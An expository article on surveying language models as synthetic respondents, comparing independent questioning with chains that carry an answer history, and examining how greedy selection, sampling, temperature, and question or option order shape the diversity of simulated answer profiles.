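# Eliciting diverse survey responses from a language model by conditioning each answer on its earlier ones

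## How a language model is surveyed, and what is wrong with the spread of its answers

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Researchers have put survey questions to such models since the early 2020s. Some want to know whose opinions a model reproduces. Others want a cheap substitute for human respondents, and they usually use silicon sampling, in which the model answers a survey as a person with given attributes, such as a woman in her thirties. The researcher repeats this for many such people to build a synthetic population.

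Most studies use independent questioning, which asks each question in a fresh prompt containing no earlier answers. The alternative is to give the model a whole questionnaire one question at a time and keep an answer history, the earlier questions and the model's answers, in the prompt. Each new answer is the option with the highest predicted probability. One complete pass through the questionnaire is a chain, and different chains are meant to resemble different respondents. This method is appealing because, under independent questioning, the answers to any one question are poorly distributed and no answer depends on the earlier ones.

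### Reading an answer off the probabilities

The procedure that most later studies follow comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing poll of US adults. Each prompt gives a question, lists the options on separate lines under the letters A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The next token should then be a letter, and the researcher looks up the model's probability for each letter rather than having the model write one.

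Those probabilities rarely add up to 1, because other tokens could also come next. Suppose a Yes/No question yields 0.30 for "A" (Yes), 0.10 for "B" (No) and 0.60 for everything else. The researcher drops the 0.60 and divides each letter's probability by the letters' total of 0.40, which gives 0.75 for Yes and 0.25 for No. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same result, so the renormalised figures don't show how likely the model was to answer with either letter. Santurkar and colleagues also left out the "refused" option before normalising and reported refusals separately.

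Some commercial interfaces return only the most probable tokens. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) surveyed OpenAI's models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, they could see only the top five and had to assign a small value to any missing option. A more serious concern is that the probabilities of the answer letters may be unreliable. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer from ten open-weight models. They reversed the options or removed the letters, then checked whether the answers stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, first-token probabilities scored 0.27 in the largest models, while forcing the model to write out one of the valid options scored 0.74.

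There are two ways to choose an answer from the probabilities. Maximum-probability selection, also called greedy or argmax selection, takes the most probable option, so in the example it returns Yes every time. Sampling draws an option at random according to the probabilities, so it returns Yes in about three runs out of four. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T). At T = 1 the example keeps its odds of 3 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches maximum-probability selection. High temperatures push all options towards the same probability.

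The kind of model matters as much as the setting. A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots, has been trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its output.

### Answer shares, joint distributions and answer profiles

Take two invented towns of 100 people each. The survey asks whether the respondent attends religious services, and whether shops should close on Sundays.

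| Services, Sunday closing | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes | 40 | 25 |
| Yes, No | 10 | 25 |
| No, Yes | 10 | 25 |
| No, No | 40 | 25 |

The answer shares are the proportions of respondents choosing each option of one question. They are the same in both towns, where half the people say Yes to each question. The joint distribution is the probability of each combination of answers, and it differs between the towns. In the first, churchgoers mostly want the shops closed, while in the second they are no more likely than others to want them closed. An answer profile is one respondent's full set of answers, such as (Yes, No). Two Yes/No questions have four possible profiles, and 25 have more than 33 million.

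Four surveys often supply the human answers in such comparisons. The American Community Survey is the US Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey, and its public file for 2019 holds the anonymised answers of about 3.2 million people. The American National Election Studies ask US residents about vote choice and partisanship. The World Values Survey covers social, religious and political values in many countries. The European Social Survey has asked people across Europe about their attitudes every two years since 2002.

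### Instruction-tuned models: almost no variation

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model then known as GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study at temperature 1. Each run was a fresh call containing all of a study's questions. In six of the studies they could not do the analysis they had planned, because the model gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99% of runs. One study offered a choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50, either for certain or as a 1% chance of each. The model chose the kiss in all 1,040 runs. Human respondents in an earlier large replication had split roughly in half.

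When Park and colleagues asked the model for its political orientation, 99.6% of runs gave the answer strongly conservative. When they reversed the order of the options, 99.3% gave strongly liberal. Each time, the answer was the last option listed. Option order doesn't explain all the uniform answers, though, because six of the nine they tested this way stayed the same after the reversal. Adding personas didn't vary the answers where they tried it. With random demographic details in the prompt, the model still judged in all 982 runs that it was impermissible to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others.

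Santurkar and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of the answer options. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave a single option a probability above 0.99, so repeated sampling would almost always return the same answer.

That model is long out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. As a baseline, *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash each question 300 times at temperature 0.7, without personas. The average entropy of the answers, a measure of spread that is zero when every answer is the same, was 0.0161. The prompt asked for the answer of "an average adult respondent", which tends to encourage a single reply. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used specific personas instead. They asked GPT-4o 20 opinion questions, with five personas per question, and repeated each pairing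 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 of the 100 pairings, all 50 answers were identical, and in 80 pairings, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses.

Raising the temperature does little to widen the spread of answers. When Jang and colleagues asked for answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, the two leading scores were so far apart that producing the split would have required a temperature near 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a "1" with a set probability and a "0" otherwise, and found that the answers jumped from nearly all "0" to nearly all "1" as the requested probability passed one half. Using the maximum temperature made essentially no difference, and seven other models behaved the same way. For open-ended questions, Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, found that raising the temperature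 from 0.7 to 1 increased the variety of opinion only negligibly.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cautions that the GPT-3.5 result does not establish that training on human feedback causes narrow answers in later models. Jang and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence. They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On the stated-proportions task, three base models had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and their instruction-tuned versions had average errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In the OLMo-2 family, whose intermediate versions are public, the error grew at every stage of further training, from 0.24 to 0.44. Additional training on text without instructions did not increase a base model's error. According to its developer's public description, one of the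 instruction-tuned models had no feedback stage, so the larger error can be attributed to instruction training broadly, but not yet to any one component.

The same experiments suggest that the models hold more information than their single answers show. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for a whole population in one call, the distance from the Pew results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they pooled the answers of 100 personas.

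*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of silicon samples is about 24% of that in the World Values Survey, with no variation on eight items. Conventional statistical predictors can also produce too narrow a spread. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a random forest had a variance ratio of 0.72, where 1 would match the human spread, and language models ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. Anything that predicts a person's answer from a handful of attributes will drift towards the typical answer for people of that description. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the task, though this hardly explains a model's failure to produce a 70/30 split when told to.

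### Base models: answers close to uniform

Base models have the opposite problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, the newest from 2024, 25 questions from the American Community Survey and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They measured spread by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options share it equally. Among people, entropy varies greatly between questions. It is high for sex, which is nearly evenly split, and low for whether the respondent has given birth in the past year, since most have not. Among base models, entropy hardly varied with the question but depended on model size, and it was often close to 1 for the larger models.

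The option labels largely explained this. To isolate their effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented each question with its options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and measured how much more probability than chance the models gave to whichever option was labelled "A". All 43 models showed a substantial bias of this kind, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. When the researchers relabelled "B" as "I", small models shifted to "I", perhaps because "A" and "I" often begin English sentences.

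Averaging the answers over all the orders, a standard correction in survey research, brought the base models' normalised entropy to about 1, whatever the question or model size. Shuffling the options can produce this balance by itself, whatever the question is. For example, if a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.9 regardless of what A stands for, "male" gets 0.9 when it is listed first and 0.1 when "female" is listed first, which averages to exactly 0.5.

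Instruction-tuned models differed more from question to question after the same correction, yet their answers mostly remained more spread out than the census. Even for GPT-4, only six of the 25 questions came closer to the census than to a uniform distribution. This seems to contradict the collapse described above, but the two findings fit together. Park and colleagues' political question gave nearly all conservatives in one order and nearly all liberals in the other; average the two and the sample looks evenly divided. A further consequence is that a model will appear to "represent" whichever social group happens to have the most evenly spread answers, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this on opinion surveys too. (They also had models fill in the questionnaire in sequence, with results that bore little resemblance to census records.)

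Later work confirms that the order of the options affects a model's answers, but not that models always favor option A. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) had nine instruction-tuned models write out their answers to 62 World Values Survey questions, 25 times each. Every model chose an option more often when it was listed last, in one case more than 20 times as often. Larger models also repeated their answers more often.

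It is less settled whether base models' answers offer anything beyond an even spread. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer letters. Its models replied in free text to 59 economic questions from Pew without seeing the options, and a second model sorted the replies into categories. The base models' average total variation distance from the human answers was 0.25 to 0.27, against 0.37 to 0.46 for their instruction-tuned counterparts. A uniform guess would have scored 0.27, so the base models did little or no better than that on this measure. But their answers still had some content without the letters. On a measure that treats a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error, they beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the differences between their simulated Democrats, Republicans and other groups followed the human pattern fairly well.

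*SimBench* (2025) finds that base models are more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models are more accurate where people agree. This is roughly what one would expect if base models spread their answers and instruction-tuned models concentrated them, largely regardless of the question.

### Why separate questions do not add up to a respondent

Even if a model's answer shares matched the human ones on every question, asking the questions independently would not simulate individual respondents. If the second prompt contains no trace of the first answer, the probability of any pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. In the two-towns example, each combination gets half times half, or a quarter, so the researcher always gets the second town, even when the real population is the first.

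Adding a persona to the prompt only partly fixes this. Simulated churchgoers and simulated atheists may well differ on both questions, which produces some correlation across the whole sample. But Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that independent questioning still pairs answers at random among generated respondents with the same attributes. They illustrate the problem without a language model, by drawing each answer separately from the real answer shares of the World Values Survey. The answer shares for every question match the human data, yet real respondents' answers are farther from those of the nearest artificial respondent than from those of the nearest other human.

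The probability of the second answer given the first is missing. The joint probability of two answers is the probability of the first multiplied by this conditional probability, which a model can supply only if the first answer is in its context when it answers the second question.

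## Building the history of earlier answers

Putting a whole questionnaire to a model with an answer history takes six steps.

1. Set the starting condition, which is whatever differs between chains before the model chooses freely: question order, option order, a forced first answer or a persona.
2. Ask question 1.
3. Choose an answer, by maximum-probability selection or by sampling, and record it.
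4. Append the question and the recorded answer to the prompt, and add the next question below them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every question has an answer. The recorded answers make up one answer profile.
6. Clear the answer history and start the next chain from step 1.

Here is how the prompt grows over three invented questions when the model chooses Yes, Yes and No.

| Call | Prompt | Recorded answer |
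|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you attend religious services? A. Yes B. No. Answer: | A |
| 2 | Do you attend religious services? A. Yes B. No. Answer: A. Should shops close on Sundays? A. Yes B. No. Answer: | A |
| 3 | Do you attend religious services? A. Yes B. No. Answer: A. Should shops close on Sundays? A. Yes B. No. Answer: A. Should schools hold a daily prayer? A. Yes B. No. Answer: | B |

The multiplication rule for two answers extends to a whole profile. For n questions, the model's probability for a profile is

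P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where a₁ is the answer to question 1 and the vertical bar means "given". Sampling at temperature 1 draws profiles with exactly these probabilities. Maximum-probability selection produces one profile per starting condition, so a second chain differs from the first only if something in step 1 has changed. The joint distribution may also depend on the question order. Nothing guarantees that a model asked about Sunday closing first would give the four combinations of the first two answers the same probabilities.

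### Where the practice came from

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, described an early version called "response memory". They first gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 21 items of the Human Values Scale, part of the European Social Survey, in separate prompts. Each item describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a six-point scale. The researchers then repeated the survey with all the previous items and answers in the prompt, because people can usually remember their earlier answers.

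Without the history, GPT-3 rated all ten values on the scale as important, with averages between 4.5 and just under 6 out of 6. With it, security fell from 5.9 to 2.7 and conformity from 4.5 to 2.2, while self-direction stayed above 5. The correlations between values had all been weak, but many became strong. Achievement and power correlated at 0.92, close to the 0.98 in the human reference data, but universalism and stimulation correlated at −0.94, compared with 0.28 among humans. The effect of the earlier answers is hard to isolate because the longer prompts also contained the earlier questions. Miotto and colleagues add that the scale may have been in GPT-3's training data.

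In 2023, several groups gave language models entire political questionnaires, one question after another. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list four such studies, three of them about ChatGPT. These studies usually aimed to turn one set of answers into a political score for the model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead used chains of answers to build a population. They asked each model 25 American Community Survey questions in the official order, sampled every answer, and generated 100,000 completed questionnaires from each open-weight model and 500 from GPT-4.

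In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) placed a backstory, a first-person life story, ahead of the answer history. For their method, Anthology, they prompted a base model with "Tell me about yourself" and sampled about 10,000 backstories at temperature 1. Instruction-tuned models gave short, evasive ones. A backstory may not mention age or income, so the researchers asked the model demographic questions several times with each backstory in the prompt and turned the answers into probabilities. They then paired each real survey respondent with a backstory whose likely demographics matched the respondent's.

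In the survey, each prompt began with the backstory, followed by all the previous questions and answers and then the new question. Moon and colleagues included the previous questions and answers under every method they compared, so their results measure the benefit of backstories but not of the answer history.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) replaced the single request with a longer interview and used a language model to review the generated replies. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) follows the same procedure. The model answers each interview question with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and a critic model filters out poor replies. A backstory made this way is also a chain, but its answers are open-ended rather than chosen from a list of options.

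*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) turned the procedure into a web platform with a pool of 34,907 such backstories. The user writes a questionnaire and selects personas, and the platform appends each question and answer to the prompt before asking the next. In the published examples, every question includes an instruction to answer "keeping in mind your previous answers". Yu and colleagues report, citing the Anthology work, that this instruction makes the answers more consistent. It also makes correlations between answers harder to interpret, since some of the agreement may come from the instruction.

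No single paper seems to have introduced the method of generating many respondents by combining a full answer history with maximum-probability selection. Miotto and colleagues came close by including temperature 0 among their settings, which for a one-digit answer amounts to maximum-probability selection. But they ran only one such chain, which produced a single profile with scores of 6 out of 6 for stimulation and 2 for conformity.

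### Ways of carrying the answers forward

The prompt in the table above is a question-and-answer transcript. It looks like the worked examples that researchers often place before a test question, and a base model can continue it without training in conversation. But the transcript repeats the answer letters, so after several As in a row, a model may favour another A regardless of the option's content.

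An interview script has the same content but labels the questions "Interviewer" and the answers "Me", which presents all the answers as the words of one person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this style for questions from the 2016 American National Election Study. For the census questions, their default was a bullet-point summary of the earlier answers. A summary can save space by leaving out the options the model did not choose. Even with all 25 questions answered, their prompts stayed under 1,024 tokens. However, to write a summary, the researcher has to reword each answer as a statement, and that wording could influence later answers.

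The conclusions were the same for all three formats on the open-weight models. However, the test was whether a classifier could tell the generated questionnaires from census records, and it could do so with over 90% accuracy for every model. With accuracy already so close to the maximum, the test would probably miss a modest difference between formats.

With instruction-tuned models, each question can instead be a separate message from the user and each answer a message from the model. This format matches the conversations these models were trained on, and it marks the earlier answers as the model's own. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used it to study how one answer affects another. The opening instruction tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then asks, for example, whether chess is a sport, writes Yes or No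 in the model's place, and asks a second question about chess. The two versions differ by only one token, so, unlike in the GPT-3 study, the earlier question cannot explain any difference in the second answer. Armstrong reads the probabilities of the second answer rather than selecting or sampling one.

A partial history contains a few earlier answers, drawn at random for each new question. The prompt stops growing once it holds that number, but for most pairs of answers, the model generates the later one without seeing the earlier one. With three answers per prompt, each of the 24 previous answers has a one-in-eight chance of being included for question 25. An omitted answer can still influence the new one indirectly if it affected an answer that was included.

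The researcher can also put all the questions in one prompt and have the model answer them in one reply. Later answers can still depend on earlier ones, because the model writes them in order. But unlike a person being interviewed, the model already has the later questions in its prompt when it answers the first. The researcher also cannot inspect or choose an answer before the model moves on to the next.

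### What a full history costs

In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) compared the calls, tokens and time needed by three modes of QSTN, their open-source software for surveying language models. Single-item mode asks each question independently, sequential mode asks one question after another in the same conversation, and battery mode puts all the questions in one prompt. They used Llama-3.3-70B to answer 16 questions about how warmly respondents feel towards various social groups. The calls and tokens below are for one persona, and the times are for 7,530 personas run three times each.

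| Mode | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |

The sequential figure grows quickly with the length of the questionnaire. Suppose a prompt with one question has b tokens, and each earlier question with its answer adds h tokens. If every call resends the full history, n questions require

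bn + hn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term is the cost of the history, and it grows roughly with the square of n. The figures in the table imply a b of 268 and an h of about 33. At 16 questions, the history nearly doubles the input. At 100 questions of the same length, it would multiply the input by about seven. With a long backstory in every prompt, b is much larger and the history makes up a smaller share of the total.

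Prefix caching avoids some of the repeated work by storing the computations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when the next prompt begins the same way. This works well for a growing transcript, where each prompt contains the previous one unchanged, but not for a random selection of earlier answers, which changes from one question to the next. QSTN applies prefix caching automatically when it runs models locally, but the sequential run took almost three times as long as the single-item run.

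Speed is also limited because the model can't be asked question 2 until it has answered question 1. Different chains can run at the same time, and Anamnesis processes many personas at once but each persona's questions in order. The number of calls, before any retries, is the number of personas multiplied by the number of questions. When Yu and colleagues asked their whole pool seven questions about political attitudes, that came to about 244,000 calls.

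Kreutner and colleagues recommend battery mode as the default when persona prompts are long. They tested ten instruction-tuned models with each model's default sampling settings. For Llama-3.3-70B, answers within demographic subgroups were about 8% closer to human answers in battery mode than in single-item mode. Sequential mode also improved on single-item mode for that model, but by less. The best mode varied among the smaller models, and Kreutner and colleagues advise testing the alternatives for each model and task.

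A compromise is to group the questions into several prompts, so that the researcher sends the instructions and the respondent's profile once per group instead of once per question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, note that in a typical World Values Survey prompt the instructions, profile and some example answers take up 491 tokens, while the question takes up only 71. They group related questions and begin with those they expect to be easiest, so that later answers build on reliable ones. They expect a question to be easier if it is similar to questions that the real respondent has already answered, so the method needs some human data. Compared with one question per prompt, it cut token use by more than half and ran between 3.3 and 14 times as fast.

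### Refusals and unreadable answers

Each step in a chain needs an answer, but models do not always give a usable one. If the researcher compares only the renormalised probabilities of the option letters, one letter will nearly always have the highest probability, even when the model would almost certainly have refused or replied in some other way. That letter then enters the history, and every later answer is conditioned on a choice the model would hardly ever have written. Saving the letters' total probability before renormalising at each step would at least show where this happened.

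The problem is easier to see when models write their answers out. In the separate-prompt part of their study, Miotto and colleagues had to exclude 1.73% of GPT-3's answers to a personality questionnaire, mostly because the model replied in words instead of a number. One reply was "I would not feel like panicking even in an emergency". When questions are asked independently, the researcher loses one data point for each unusable reply. In a chain, the researcher also has to decide what the next prompt should contain, and cleaning the data afterwards cannot undo the reply's effect on later answers.

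Keeping a refusal word for word in the history preserves what the model wrote but may make further refusals more likely. Leaving the question out avoids this, but later answers then cannot depend on the missing one. Asking again works with sampling, but it favours whatever the model says when it does comply. With maximum-probability selection, repeating the same prompt should produce the same reply, so the researcher has to change the wording or restrict the model to the listed options.

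Anamnesis applies the restriction first and, if that fails, uses a smaller language model to extract an answer from the reply. In the run with seven political questions, 34,905 of the 34,907 personas completed the chain this way. But a high completion rate does not show that the model would have given those answers freely. Offering "don't know" as an option would record some of the uncertainty in the history as an answer.

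## Choosing the most probable answer, and where variety then comes from

At each step of a chain, the researcher has a probability for every listed option and must write a single answer into the history. Under maximum-probability selection, the answer to question t is

aₜ = argmaxₐ p(a | qₜ, hₜ),

where qₜ is the question and hₜ is everything before it in the prompt: the starting condition plus the earlier questions and answers. The term argmaxₐ means "the option a with the highest value".

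Only the ranking of the options matters, so neither renormalising the probabilities nor changing the temperature affects the choice. A 51% to 49% lead adds the same letter to the history as a 99% to 1% lead, so the next prompt does not include the size of the lead.

Machine-learning researchers have used the same rule since 2009, under the name "classifier chains", for items that can have several labels, such as a piece of music that expresses several emotions. A program predicts the first label, adds that prediction to its input, predicts the second label, and continues down the list. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work and gives the same rule, with earlier labels in place of earlier answers. But a classifier chain is meant to find the one correct set of labels for each item, while a survey researcher wants many respondents who differ from one another.

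### One starting condition, one profile

The starting condition determines every answer in the chain, because each prompt determines one answer, which is then added to the next prompt. K starting conditions therefore produce at most K distinct profiles, with an entropy of at most log₂ K bits, however many times the researcher repeats each one.

A sample of K people can't contain more than K profiles either, so the bound is not a defect in itself. It matters when there are few starting conditions, or when many lead to the same profile. The second case is likely with instruction-tuned models. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gave a small Qwen3 model pairs of yes/no questions in both orders and recorded the probability of each answer instead of selecting one. The probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs, and for seven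 of eight pairs when the model answered as a survey respondent. With probabilities that extreme, a new starting condition either leaves an answer unchanged or flips it.

Rounding is the one exception to the bound. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a total. A graphics processor may use a different order when it handles several prompts at once (a batch), and this can reverse two options whose scores are nearly equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often this happens at 32,640 positions in ordinary text, using a model with half a billion parameters. Processing 32 sequences together instead of one at a time changed the top token 62 times, or 0.19% of the time. In all 62 cases, the two leading scores differed by less than 0.05, which is a lead of about 51 to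 49 at most. Running the same sequences alone a second time changed nothing.

If that rate applied to survey answers, about 1 in 20 chains of 25 questions would change. The effect is awkward to test for because it depends on prompt length. In one set of runs, batching altered the gap between the two leading scores at about 55% of positions in 256-token sequences and at none in 512-token sequences. A chain's prompt grows with every question, so reproducing the answer to one question does not guarantee that the others can be reproduced.

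Rounding is more likely to change a longer output. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt produced different text from the 58th token onwards when the software processed eight copies together, although larger batches matched the original. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always selecting the most probable token. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations when the calculations used a 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. A questionnaire with one token per answer should be much more stable, and any extra profiles produced by rounding would not reflect differences between people.

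### Two questions worked through

Suppose a model's answers to two yes/no questions have the joint probabilities in the second column below. The other columns show what maximum-probability selection returns.

| Answers to questions 1 and 2 | Model's probability | Asked independently | Question 1 first | Question 2 first | Order by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes | 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
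| Yes, No | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No, Yes | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No, No | 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

When asked each question independently, the model answers Yes to question 1 with probability 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, and Yes to question 2 with probability 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The most probable answers are therefore Yes to question 1 and No to question 2, but the model gives that combination a probability of only 0.25.

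A chain that begins with question 1 also records Yes for that question. The probability of Yes to question 2 is then 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, so the chain ends at (Yes, Yes). A chain that begins with question 2 records No, which has probability 0.65. The probability of No to question 1 is then 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62, so the chain ends at (No, No), the most probable of the four profiles.

If a coin toss decides the question order for each simulated respondent, half the sample answers Yes to both questions and half answers No to both. The two mixed profiles, which hold 30% of the probability, never appear. The Yes share on question 1 is 50% instead of 55%, which is fairly close, but on question 2 it is 50% instead of 35%.

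The association between the answers is also too strong. In the model's own distribution, the correlation is

(0.30 − 0.55 × 0.35) / √(0.55 × 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.65) ≈ 0.45.

In the generated sample it is exactly 1, because each answer determines the other. Entropy over the four profiles (−Σ p log₂ p) falls from about 1.77 bits to 1 bit, the maximum possible with two starting conditions.

Sampling at temperature 1 recovers all four profiles, whichever question comes first. For example, the probability of (Yes, Yes) is 0.55 × 0.545 = 0.30 when question 1 comes first and 0.35 × 0.857 = 0.30 when question 2 does. A thousand sampled chains would contain about 300 (Yes, Yes), 250 (Yes, No), 50 (No, Yes) and 400 (No, No) profiles.

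### Why the best answer at each step can miss the best profile

The chain that began with question 1 ended at a profile with probability 0.30, although (No, No) had probability 0.40. Its first step compared the total probability of each answer to question 1. Yes had 0.55, split between two fairly likely profiles, while No had 0.45, nearly all of it from (No, No). The chain therefore chose Yes, after which it could no longer reach (No, No).

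This can happen even when the probabilities are known exactly. Teisseyre (2016), in *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning*, gives an example in which the first answer is Yes with probability 0.6. After a Yes, the second answer is equally likely to be Yes or No, and after a No, it is Yes with probability 0.9. The stepwise rule reaches a profile with probability 0.30 and misses (No, Yes), which has probability 0.36. In a three-label example from Read and colleagues, the stepwise path has probability 0.268 and the best path 0.288, and the two paths differ on every label.

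The same thing can happen within a single answer if the model writes out the option instead of giving a letter. Suppose "Agree" has probability 0.40, "Strongly agree" 0.35 and "Strongly disagree" 0.25. The first word is "Strongly" with probability 0.60, so choosing the most probable word each time produces "Strongly agree", even though "Agree" is the most probable option.

Finding the most probable profile requires a search. Checking every combination is practical for up to about 15 yes/no questions, according to Teisseyre. Beam search takes less computation because it keeps only a fixed number of the most probable partial profiles at each step, but it can still miss the most probable full profile. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) reports that the running time of one exact method grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable profile. For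 a profile of 25 answers, 1/p is about 265 if the answers' probabilities average 0.8 and about 350,000 if they average 0.6.

But even a perfect search would return only one respondent, and an unusual one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All heads is the most probable sequence, but it almost never occurs in a long run of tosses, since about a tenth should be tails. Similarly, if 80% of people give the same answer to each of 25 unrelated questions, the most probable profile has the majority answer to every question. Only about one person in 265 would answer that way, and the average person would be in the minority on five questions.

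Lowering the temperature is a compromise between sampling and choosing the most probable answer, but it has a similar problem. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between applying the temperature to each token and applying it to the probability of the whole text. Applying it to each token is easy and standard. Applying it to the whole text keeps whole texts in the same order of probability, but sampling exactly from the resulting distribution is impractical for open-ended text.

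In the two-question example, a temperature of 0.5 gives (No, No) a probability of 51% when applied to whole profiles. Applied answer by answer, it gives 39% if question 1 comes first and 56% if question 2 does. At temperature 1, all three figures are 40%. Sampling answer by answer at a low temperature can therefore create an effect of question order by itself.

### Question order

Shuffling the questions creates many possible starting conditions. Six questions have 720 possible orders, and 25 have more than 10²⁵. The number of different profiles may still be small, as in the example, where both orders produced the same pair of answers.

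Variety that comes from question order is hard to interpret. In the 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. Question order changed some people's answers, but most of the disagreement about Clinton existed in either order. In the worked example, reversing the order changes the Yes share on both questions from 100% to 0%, so all the disagreement in the sample comes from the order, and a difference between two chains does not correspond to a difference between two kinds of people.

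Researchers who use classifier chains treat order as a nuisance. One of their earliest remedies was to run many chains in random orders and combine the results into a single prediction. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) first train the model on complete questionnaires from real respondents. They also use a fresh random order for each questionnaire they generate, but they sample the answers and give the model a respondent's background, so variety does not depend on order alone.

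The worked example assumed that both orders share one table of joint probabilities, which may not be true of a real model. Kang and Huang and colleagues both define a separate joint distribution for each order for this reason.

Suppose the model's probability of answering Yes to question 2 when it comes first is 0.60 instead of 0.35, and it then answers Yes to question 1. Both orders now end at (Yes, Yes), so the coin toss adds no variety. There may also be no single most probable profile, since each order can have its own. Sampling doesn't remove this inconsistency between orders. With shuffled questions, it draws from an average of the different joint distributions.

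### Option order and near-ties

Changing the order of the options can add variety because models often favour an answer for its letter or position. Whether this matters depends on how close the options' probabilities are. Suppose, in the worked example, that the model adds 0.3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's). An even split would then become 57% to 43%.

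Question 1 comes first in the chain, and without the bias its log-odds are 0.20 in favour of Yes. If Yes is listed first in both questions, the chain still ends at (Yes, Yes). If No is listed first, the modest bias toward the first option outweighs this lead, and the model answers No. The log-odds for question 2 are then −2.08, so the chain ends at (No, No). Under sampling, the same change in order would move the Yes share on question 1 from 62% to 48%.

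The next table shows the results when the researcher lists each question's options in both orders and uses the four resulting starting conditions equally often. Question 1 always comes first.

| Bias towards the first option (log-odds) | Yes, Yes | Yes, No | No, Yes | No, No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model's own probabilities | 30% | 25% | 5% | 40% |

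The second row resembles the last only by coincidence. With the model's underlying opinion unchanged, a smaller bias leaves a single profile and a larger one makes all four equally common.

The Gumbel-max trick, which Aboulalaâ describes, adds a disturbance that would give the right proportions. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the highest total. This selects each option with exactly its own probability, so it is a way of sampling. Swapping the options adds a disturbance whose size depends on the model's bias, and there is no reason to expect it to produce those proportions.

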